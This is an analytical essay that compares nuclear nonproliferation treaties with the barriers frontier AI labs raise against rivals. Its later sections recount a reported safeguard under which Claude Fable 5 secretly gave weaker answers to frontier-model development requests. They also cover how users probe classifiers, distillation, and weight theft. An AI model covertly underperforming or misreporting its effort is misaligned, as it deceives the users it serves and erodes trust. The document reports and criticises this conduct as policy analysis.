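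| VI | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | All members, but chiefly a matter for the weapon states | A promise to negotiate a limit |

Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts only what the weapon states give to others. It forbids the United States to hand a bomb to Germany, for example, but not to build ten thousand more for itself. Article II bars non-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons at all, although Article X lets any member withdraw on three months' notice.

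Article IV creates the treaty's hardest practical problem, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that many early control proposals opened with this dual nature of nuclear energy. The treaty dealt with it by letting states have the technology and inspecting how they used it.

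Article VI is the only article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that could have slowed the weapon states. It includes no warhead cap, deadline or inspections, and leaves the actual limits to later treaties.

### Who has to let inspectors in

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, conducts the inspections under Article III. A non-weapon state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare what they find with the accounts, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice in time if a state diverts roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

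For two decades the inspectors looked mainly at what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member with inspected facilities, had run a secret enrichment programme. In 1997 the agency therefore drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

Article III does not require the five weapon states to accept inspection. Each has made a "voluntary offer" to the IAEA, listing civilian facilities that inspectors may visit. The government leaves out anything it considers important to national security and can take facilities off the list. The agency inspects a few of the listed facilities, but the offers do not let it count warheads. They were partly a concession to countries such as West Germany and Japan, which worried that inspection would put only their own nuclear industries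 at a commercial disadvantage.

### The suppliers' clubs

India never joined the NPT. In 1974 it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. Since 1992 its members have generally required a buyer without recognised weapon status to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. The rules are not legally binding, and in 2008 the group made an exception for India.

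The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments set up in 1987, does the same for delivery systems. Its strictest rules cover the export of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, but do not limit the missiles a member builds for itself. The United States and Russia are both members, and both are replacing their intercontinental missiles (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026).

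Export controls on AI models and chips have the same structure: the seller's government restricts the buyer and leaves the seller's own use alone.

### Fewer nuclear states, more warheads

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The nine that have them today are the five recognised weapon states, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built a few bombs but dismantled them before its government admitted to the programme in 1993, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and agreed to return them to Russia.

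The NPT is only part of the reason more countries did not build nuclear weapons. Bombs are expensive, and many governments did not want one. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. The treaty did not stop North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, inspections made secret programmes riskier, and a government that wanted to forgo nuclear weapons had some assurance that its neighbours would do the same.

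The arsenals of the weapon states developed very differently. In the next table, the figures for 1968 and 1986 come from the Norris and Kristensen series. The 2026 figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep up to date. These figures include about 2,400 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Estimated warheads | 1968 | 1986 | January 2026 |
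|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29,224 | 24,401 | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 9,399 | 45,000 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 280 | 300 | 225 |
| France | 36 | 355 | 370 |
| China | 35 | 425 | 620 |
| All five | 38,974 | 70,481 | 11,677 |

In the 18 years after the NPT opened for signature, the five states' combined arsenal grew by 81%. Most of the growth was Soviet, but France's arsenal grew about tenfold and China's twelvefold. The US arsenal had peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. It later shrank as the United States retired older weapons, but the country kept competing by building more accurate missiles that carried several warheads each.

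The NPT was fairly successful at keeping nuclear weapons from newcomers, but it did not prevent the weapon states from building the largest arsenals in history. It did not cause this build-up, which was under way long before 1968.

### The quarrel over Article VI

Many non-weapon states regard this as a broken promise, because they gave up nuclear weapons under inspection while the weapon states kept theirs. India has also attacked the division between the two groups as discriminatory. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, called it "nuclear apartheid".

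The legal dispute is over how much a duty to negotiate requires. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice split seven to seven over the legality of using them, but the judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. On this reading, a government that negotiates indefinitely does not meet its obligation. The opinion was not binding and set no deadline. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, later sued nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. In 2016 the court dismissed the three cases that reached it without ruling on whether anyone had broken the obligation.

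The weapon states point out that Article VI applies to every member, has no timetable and also mentions general disarmament, which covers conventional forces. They can cite the large cuts in nuclear arsenals since 1986 as well.

Another reply is that the treaty was a bargain that also benefited non-weapon states. A country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have it either, and it needs inspectors to be sure they don't. This helps explain why the treaty still has 191 members despite decades of complaint. The reply is a good argument that Articles II and III were worth accepting, but it does not show that the weapon states have kept Article VI.

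The most recent review conference, held in New York in April and May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. According to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president then asked for agreement on at least a better review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

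Without the dispute over Iran, the conference might have adopted a text that placed few demands on the weapon states. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five weapon states, which disagreed about much else, had worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) records that the deletions included a successor to the last US-Russian arms treaty, a halt to the production of bomb material, and the principle that the NPT's indefinite extension does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the treaty regardless.

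### A test ban that moved the tests

Some treaties did bind the states that had the bomb. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had hoped to ban all tests but could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, so they left underground tests legal.

The weapon states that signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved their testing underground. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 tests in the 14 years before the ban and about 495 in the 27 years after it, or roughly 16 a year before and 18 a year after. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did much less to limit weapons development, because engineers could still test new designs.

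France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. For countries that signed before they had a bomb, the ban also made it harder to develop one, since underground tests cost more and need more preparation.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. It has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Nevertheless, North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, though the United States alleges that China held a secret test in 2020.

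### What the arms treaties counted

The first agreement to limit long-range missiles, signed in 1972 after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of launchers held by the United States and the Soviet Union. Each government could count the other's silos and submarines in satellite photographs, so neither had to let in inspectors. But the photographs did not show how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries fitted several to each missile, so the same number of launchers came to carry far more warheads.

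The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. A complete ban was easier to check than a cap, because a single missile of a forbidden type was enough to prove a violation. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, visited bases, and kept watch outside one missile factory in each country for 13 years. The treaty allowed both countries to remove the warheads before destroying the missiles and use them again. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

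The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) cut each side's long-range forces to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Each missile counted as a fixed number of warheads set by its type, whatever it actually carried, and a bomber full of ordinary nuclear bombs counted as one warhead. These rules were crude, but inspectors could apply them.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted a weapon. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and checked its number of warheads by counting the objects on its front section, which were covered to hide their design.

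The treaty still counted each bomber as one warhead. Kristensen, Korda and their colleagues also count the weapons stored at bomber bases, so their totals for deployed long-range warheads, 1,670 for the United States and 1,796 for Russia, are well above the treaty's limit. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, pointed out a larger gap in arms treaties, which had traditionally ignored short-range weapons and stored warheads and had not required any country to destroy a warhead.

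Political change made the fall from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 possible, though officials often credit the treaties. Kristensen and colleagues place the overwhelming part of the reduction in the 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and neither side wanted to pay for so many weapons. The older yearly series spreads the decline more evenly, with about 11,000 warheads gone between 1986 and 1990 and 27,000 in the following decade, but on those figures too the cuts depended on political change. In the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced parallel withdrawals of thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The treaties made the cuts harder to reverse and gave each side evidence that the other was cutting too.

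### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year, though without verification, but Washington did not reply before the deadline (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). The two largest nuclear arsenals are now uncapped for the first time in more than half a century (AP, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, 2026).

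Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Even so, the limit seems to have had some effect. According to a US compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it at times. The treaty's expiry also ended official declarations on deployed forces, so outsiders now rely more on estimates.

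The number of usable warheads worldwide was rising before New START lapsed, from a low of 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745 at the start of 2026, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the treaty's end has accelerated the rise, because the latest full estimates date from the month before it lapsed.

Nothing has replaced the treaty. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, declared that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They announced no arms-control talks or timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the declaration "useful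 but woefully insufficient" and proposed that the five recognised weapon states freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

### Did having fewer nuclear states make cuts easier?

Supporters of nonproliferation often argue that it makes later disarmament easier, because a few states can reach a deal more easily than many. One reason to expect this is that each pair of states has a military balance to settle. Two states form one pair, nine form 36, and 20 would form 190.

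History gives this argument some support. In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union held about 98% of the five powers' warheads, so they could make deep cuts without worrying much about anyone else. Yet even the small British and French arsenals complicated the talks that led to the INF Treaty, because for years Soviet negotiators wanted those missiles to count. They dropped the demand only in 1986. The two efforts also began together. On the day the NPT opened for signature, President Johnson announced that Washington and Moscow had agreed to discuss limiting their own missiles.

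The present deadlock also fits. DW reported that President Trump wants any new agreement to include China, but Beijing refuses and Moscow considers its inclusion unnecessary. At the 2026 review conference, China's delegate accused a country with "the largest nuclear arsenal" of trying to shift its own responsibilities onto others. China has about an eighth as many warheads as the United States, and a freeze at current levels would keep it behind, which is much the same objection Stalin had in 1946. But the number of parties explains only part of the deadlock, since Washington could have accepted Russia's offer of two-sided limits while it pursued China.

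There is stronger evidence against the idea that having few weapon states leads to limits by itself. The two superpowers were just as dominant in 1975 as in 1986, and their combined arsenal grew by almost half between those years. What changed was Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev and then the end of the Cold War. Their dominance also came largely from their own build-up. They would still have held most of the world's warheads if ten more countries had acquired a few dozen each, though they might have been more reluctant to disarm.

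Keeping the number of nuclear states low probably made deep cuts easier to negotiate, but it did not make the weapon states want to make them. The first treaty that removed any of their missiles came nearly 20 years after the NPT.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The clearest parallel is in restricting outsiders, since a lab that guards its weights and blocks distillation is doing roughly what Article I and the suppliers' clubs do. Nothing in the nuclear record suggests that this will slow the lab's own work. A lab's promise to slow down once its rivals agree resembles Article VI, and will be about as hard to enforce unless it includes a numerical limit, a deadline and someone to verify compliance. When a company chooses to admit outside evaluators and decides what to redact, as Anthropic did with METR, the arrangement resembles the weapon states' voluntary offers to accept safeguards.

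The treaties on the weapon states suggest two further risks. The test ban moved testing out of the atmosphere, and a rule that applies only to released AI models may similarly move more activity inside the lab. The 1972 freeze limited launchers, but the number of warheads on them rose. A cap on the number of training runs could fail in the same way if a lab made each run larger.

No authority stood above the United States and the Soviet Union, so each had to consent to every limit on its nuclear weapons. Frontier AI labs are private companies, so a government can impose rules on those within its borders without their consent. Limits across countries would still need governments to agree, and a government may not want to restrain its own labs while foreign ones continue.

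Non-weapon states agreed to join the NPT and received benefits in return, including access to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons. A rival AI lab has not agreed to stay behind, so it has more reason than those states to look for a way around the restriction.

Copying is a much greater problem with software than with nuclear weapons. To build a bomb, a state needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and making either takes large plants that inspectors can look for. Stealing a warhead doesn't let the thief make more, but anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit. Reversing the spread would be harder too. INF inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed and know it was gone, but nobody can confirm that a company has deleted the last copy of a file.

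Counting is the part of nuclear arms control that is hardest to apply to AI. START's inspectors counted large objects at known places. No arms treaty tried to measure how fast weapons scientists were improving their designs, but a limit on the pace of AI development would have to slow the research itself. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to plutonium, because chips are physical and only a few factories make the most advanced ones. But the same chips can train a new model, test it for safety or answer customers' questions. Better software also lets a lab get more research out of each chip, so a strict cap on computing power may no longer be strict a year later.

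Finally, a warhead does not help its owner design a better warhead, so the superpowers could negotiate for decades while their arsenals grew and then dismantle most of what they had built. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, the leading lab will advance faster with each year that passes before a limit takes effect.

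## Keeping rivals from using, copying or obtaining a model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it included a safeguard against requests to help build frontier language models. Anthropic's researchers had used the same underlying model heavily before the release and continued to use it afterward. Few measures distinguish so clearly between a lab and its rivals. Most other barriers around frontier models, from contracts to chip controls, also favor the adopter over its rivals, though some burden the adopter more than this safeguard does.

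### A weaker answer, without notice

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Fable also has classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests on restricted topics. Anthropic named three of these topics in its launch post: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When the classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user got a notice.

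Anthropic left a fourth topic, "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model), out of the launch post. It described the topic only in the 319-page system card, the document that reports a lab's tests of a new model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original passage at length. Anthropic's examples were the software that prepares and runs pretraining, the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. At OpenAI, most of what agents produced at the start of 2026 was code for research and infrastructure, so the safeguard covered some of the work where AI helps a lab most.

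Fable answered these requests less well than it could, rather than refusing them or passing them to another model. Anthropic mentioned several ways of doing this. Prompt modification changes the user's instructions before the model reads them. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations, and so its behaviour, in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it. With any of these methods, the user would see an ordinary answer from Fable.

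In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review of the system card, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These numbers suggest that few customers would notice the safeguard, but it could still be important. Only a handful of organisations train frontier models, so a safeguard that affected all of them and nobody else would also affect a tiny share of traffic.

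Secrecy may have made the classifier harder to get around. People who try to evade a classifier often send many versions of a request and keep the wording that gets through. They know immediately that an attempt has failed when they see a refusal, but they learn very little from a slightly worse answer. However, secrecy also hides the classifier's mistakes. A researcher whose harmless request set it off would have no reason to complain, so Anthropic would lose the complaints it needs to make the classifier more accurate.

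### Two days later

Researchers found the passage within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) describes a backlash that included open-source developers and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Late on June 10 it announced that it would make the safeguard visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic revised the system card the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

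| | Original, June 9 | Revised, June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Flagged request from a developer's own software | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer | Anthropic blocks it, unless the developer has set up a fallback model |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or why Anthropic blocked the request |
| Stated target | Frontier LLM development | The same, with a new assurance that most AI research should be unaffected |

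The revision also dropped a reason Anthropic had originally given for the safeguard, "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", which Willison (2026) quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. This was the passage's only direct reference to self-acceleration. The revised text keeps the concern about helping other developers.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers. To discourage people from probing them, it now also charges customers for requests that the frontier LLM classifier refuses, even if the model has produced no output. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and false alarms are rarest in the categories where refusals are charged.

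The reversal made Anthropic more honest with its customers, but it did not give them Fable's full help with frontier models. It changed nothing for Anthropic's own researchers.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

The safeguard still operates in Fable 5 and in Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1. As of October 2026, the same help page covers both models and lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks", such as distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and kernels (low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations) for certain unusual chips.

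Anthropic also uses these classifiers outside the Fable line. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions them for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, labels the category "frontier_llm" and says it covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. That is a commercial description of what the system card had presented as a precaution against risk.

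It is less certain whether the safeguard applies to Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, does the same, and also advertises the model for machine-learning research loops in which it runs experiments and improves on the results. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the gap between the two versions of the model as "primarily in biology and cybersecurity".

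This omission is weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped the safeguard. The company also left it out of the Fable 5 launch post, when it was certainly active. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has no section on it, although the safeguard applies to that model according to the help page. The developer documentation does not list Fable 5.2 among the models with classifiers, but Fable 5.2 clearly has some, so nothing can be inferred from that omission. Anthropic has extended the safeguard to other new models, so it probably still applies to Fable 5.2, but the company has not confirmed this in its public descriptions of that model.

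### Other developers' speed, or everyone's

Anthropic referred readers to section 6.1 of its earlier *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, for its reasons. It wrote there that even if its own models were safe enough, it might be "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems that pose similar risks". Those developers would not necessarily have equally strong safeguards.

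The system card raises this concern after a broader one about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development". The safeguard addresses only the narrower concern. If the problem is that less careful developers are gaining speed, it makes sense for Anthropic to deny them the model and continue its own work. But if the overall pace is too high, Anthropic's own progress is part of the problem, and arguably a large part, because Anthropic is one of the labs that set the pace.

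It also fits section 6.1 rather loosely. Anthropic listed three ways its work might speed up others: they might distill its models; they might learn its methods from leaks or from studying the models; and its commercial success might attract investment to the whole field, while its orders for computing power lead suppliers to build more. The Fable 5 safeguard blocks a fourth way, in which a rival's engineers ask Claude to help write their training software. It does nothing about investment, which a very successful public release probably increases.

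In a February footnote, Anthropic gave reasons for and against faster AI development without claiming that it is bad on balance. Acceleration leaves less time to study systems advanced enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, to improve precautions, and for governments to respond. It may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states and make it more likely that advanced AI comes from something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. A company that is unsure whether acceleration is harmful has a weaker reason to slow itself down, but it can still object to speeding up developers it considers careless.

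Anthropic continued its own work. In the June system card, it reported "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before release, though it judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff. In September it was still tracking how much its newest model accelerated internal research, and found the effect in line with existing trends. According to the February report, Anthropic normally deployed its frontier models internally, including for research and model training, before releasing them.

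### The critics

Lambert's main complaint was that people who build models for a living could not trust a tool that might be secretly underperforming. Lambert called such a model "categorically misaligned", since hidden underperformance is one of the behaviours that safety researchers look for in AI systems. Lambert also thought it inconsistent that Anthropic was open about restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, where it feared disasters, but secretive about a restriction that protected its market position. Lambert asked why Anthropic did not use a visible classifier there too. Anthropic switched to one a day later, and Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

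Lambert also argues that AI is safer if many people outside the leading labs can study and build it, and visibility does not resolve that concern. Much academic and safety research involves training models, and a classifier can't always distinguish a safety experiment from a competitor's project. Willison, a programmer who follows AI closely, thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category of refusals.

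Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, worried about the effect on other safety measures. He wrote that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is hype that lets labs behave like monopolists. This damage is serious even if Anthropic's motives were good. A lab that later asks the public to accept a slowdown, or a licence for frontier training, needs people to believe that the danger is real. They have more reason to believe it when the lab's precautions hurt its own business. Anthropic's broad biology filter turned away paying customers with legitimate work, whereas the filter on frontier AI work mainly inconvenienced competitors.

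Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, made the broadest objection, arguing that concentrating these abilities slows scientific and technological progress and leaves humanity worse off. Neyshabur imagined Fable becoming "a bit dumb" when asked about AI for Alzheimer's disease. That example doesn't fit the safeguard Anthropic described very well, because a medical model rarely needs a frontier pretraining system, and Fable's biology filter was much more likely to obstruct such a project. The concern about concentration still holds, because the companies that can train the most capable general models will decide which uses of them to allow.

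The dispute also led Jeremy Howard to propose that the top lab be the one to give up its best model for frontier research.

### Why speed up a careless rival?

Anthropic's defence is that it should not help developers with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but a rule that depends on honesty mostly restrains honest customers. Anthropic argued that enforcing the terms technically keeps it from helping the customers most willing to break them.

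This is a good reason not to give a reckless lab the best available assistant, but the safeguard restricts careful labs too. The classifier sorts requests by topic, and Anthropic did not describe any exception for developers with strong safeguards of their own, so careful and reckless rivals get the same older model.

The size of the effect depends on what the rival can use instead. A lab that loses access to Fable 5 still has Opus 4.8, its own models and other companies' models. In the two-lab model described earlier, the follower gets a share s of the leader's AI help. Suppose switching to an older model lowers s from 0.5 to 0.4. The leader's speed stays at 2, while the follower's speed before copying falls from 1.2 to 1.12. The gap grows from 1.6 to 1.76, an increase of about one month at the leader's speed.

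A restriction may also speed up some of the developers it was meant to hold back, if it prompts them to put more effort and money into substitutes. Lambert reported that the episode had motivated peers who build open models, which anyone can run and modify.

Another defence is that a company has a right to protect its product. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz grants that the motive may be partly competitive but considers it "fully legitimate" for Anthropic to refuse to help others develop frontier models. Few businesses would sell a competitor the tools to replace them. Even Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict access. This defence works well for an open refusal, but it doesn't justify selling someone a model and secretly making it worse. It also gives outsiders no reason to count the refusal as a safety measure.

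### When a lead buys time

A more ambitious defence is that a careful lab with a large lead can stop to test and repair its models when it nears a dangerous level of capability, without a reckless competitor overtaking it. It couldn't do this if a rival were only a month behind. On this view, barriers against rivals help make safety work possible, even though they don't slow anyone at the front.

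The two-lab model shows what this requires. Suppose that dangerous capabilities begin 4 units ahead of the leader, which advances at 2 a year. It reaches them in two years whether the follower is 1.6 units behind or 4.8. A larger lead only delays the second lab to get there. The lead becomes extra time for safety if the leader stops just short of the dangerous level and waits. The follower then draws level after

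T = (1/c) × ln(1 + cG/F)

years, where G is the gap when the leader stops, c is the rate at which the follower closes the gap by copying, and F is the follower's speed before copying. With the original values (G = 1.6, c = 0.5 and F = 1.2), the leader can wait for about a year. With strict anti-proliferation safeguards (G = 4.8, c = 0.25 and F = 0.8), it can wait for about three years and eight months. If it never stops, it gets no extra time from either lead.

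So the defence holds if the lab uses its lead to slow down and work on safety. It would have to say beforehand which capability level or failed test would make it stop or slow down, because a lab that is ahead will always have a commercial reason to go a little further. During the wait, it would need to move researchers and chips from capabilities to safety. Anthropic put about 6% of its AI research computing into safety in one sample week, so it has a lot of room to do this. Outsiders would also need some way to check that the pause was real, since they can't easily tell a lab that has paused from one that is racing ahead in private without releasing models.

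Anthropic's description of the Fable 5 safeguard contains no such promise. The company has since backed coordinated limits on the pace of development and committed to trying a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. These are steps towards giving up some of a lead, but the safeguard would work the same way without them.

A lead over rivals can sometimes reduce risk even if the leading lab doesn't slow down. If the danger is misuse by others, defenders can use the time before those others get the same capability. Anthropic gave cybersecurity partners early access to its strongest models so that they could repair software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also argued in February that being at the frontier lets it develop practical safety methods for other companies to copy and gives it credibility with governments. But neither early access nor this influence gives people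 more time to deal with a model that escapes its maker's control inside the leading lab, because that lab will build such a model first, and on the same date, however far behind its rivals are.

### Contracts and cut-offs

The Fable 5 safeguard is a technical version of an older contractual barrier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have terms that restrict the use of their AI services to develop competing models. To enforce these terms, a lab has to discover a violation, and then it can close the account or sue. The lab may never identify a company that signs up through an intermediary or under a false name.

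In the best-known case, reported at the start of August 2025, Anthropic cut off another frontier lab, OpenAI, from Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' systems was standard industry practice, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

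OpenAI released GPT-5 within a week of losing access to Claude. The cut-off came too late to show whether it could have slowed GPT-5's development, but a lab with strong coding models of its own is unlikely to lose much. Smaller developers depend more on other companies' models, so similar rules restrict them more.

A ban on competing use doesn't restrict the lab that writes it, but it could slow that lab slightly if rivals retaliated. Anthropic's researchers, for example, would lose access to OpenAI's models. If all labs cut each other off, each would have only its own models and freely available ones for AI research, which would matter most to whichever lab had fallen behind.

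### Detecting distillation

A rival can distill a model by sending it a very large number of ordinary tasks, such as math or programming problems, and training its own model on the answers. None of the tasks needs to be suspicious. The most valuable part of a response is often the reasoning before the answer, because it gives the rival's model a method to imitate as well as a result. Labs have therefore stopped showing that reasoning in full. Anthropic gives customers a summary, and its classifiers block requests to write out the internal reasoning in the answer.

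Detecting distillation depends largely on patterns across many requests, such as thousands of accounts sending similar programming questions at similar times, because any one of those questions would look innocent on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It also sends suspected distillation requests to an older model.

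These measures have not ended the dispute. According to the Japanese site Timewell, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers in September 2026 and alleged that Moonshot had silently forwarded its own users' requests to Claude. Two days earlier, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI had jointly warned about six companies. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the charges as a smear, and Moonshot had issued its own denial in July.

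Lambert doubts that the labs have disclosed everything relevant, and thinks Anthropic has not published enough for others to judge its claims fully or to understand why it can't prevent the copying. Lambert guesses that reasoning models have a deep tendency to reveal their reasoning, and that suppressing it completely would therefore make them less intelligent. If so, a lab has to choose between a better product and one that is harder to copy.

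That choice affects customers far more than researchers. A lab's staff can still use the full model and read all its reasoning, and the lab can still distill its large models into small ones. The barrier lowers the follower's copying rate c, and it slows the lab's own research only by requiring some engineers to build detectors when they might have been improving models.

### Stolen weights

A thief who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it without the lab's classifiers, train it further, and set thousands of copies to work on AI research.

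A lab's first defence is to limit how many people and programs can reach a model's weights. When Anthropic raised its security in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to the weights and allowed only approved software on staff computers. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the files are so large. If a model fills 2 terabytes and only 100 megabits can leave each second, copying it takes about 44 hours, which gives the security team a chance to notice. A lab also has to protect its training code and research findings, since a rival can use them to build a similar model. These take up much less space, so the same speed limit does little to protect them.

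Labs commonly tie stronger security to capability thresholds in their safety policies. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for model weights. The fourth should stop most standard operations by the world's leading cyber powers. In a February report, Anthropic suggested roughly that level for any lab whose models could significantly help expert teams make new biological weapons. In June it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for such weapons, but less clearly than earlier models had. It also admitted that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting at the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. A state that stole the weights would also gain the model's ability to do AI research.

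Of all the barriers in this section, weight security is the most likely to slow the lab that adopts it. Researchers wait for approvals, lose some of their usual software and share fewer results with colleagues. Agents can do less if they can't reach the internet or move files freely. At the strictest levels, a lab might have to keep its most important research on isolated machines. The lab will look for ways to reduce these delays because they are a side effect of security, not its purpose. Good security also removes one reason to hold back, since the lab can use a powerful model internally with less fear of losing it.

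### Export controls on chips

A government can also restrict the hardware that rivals need. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and has restricted the sale of machines for making them. Like the nuclear suppliers' rules, these controls don't restrict domestic use.

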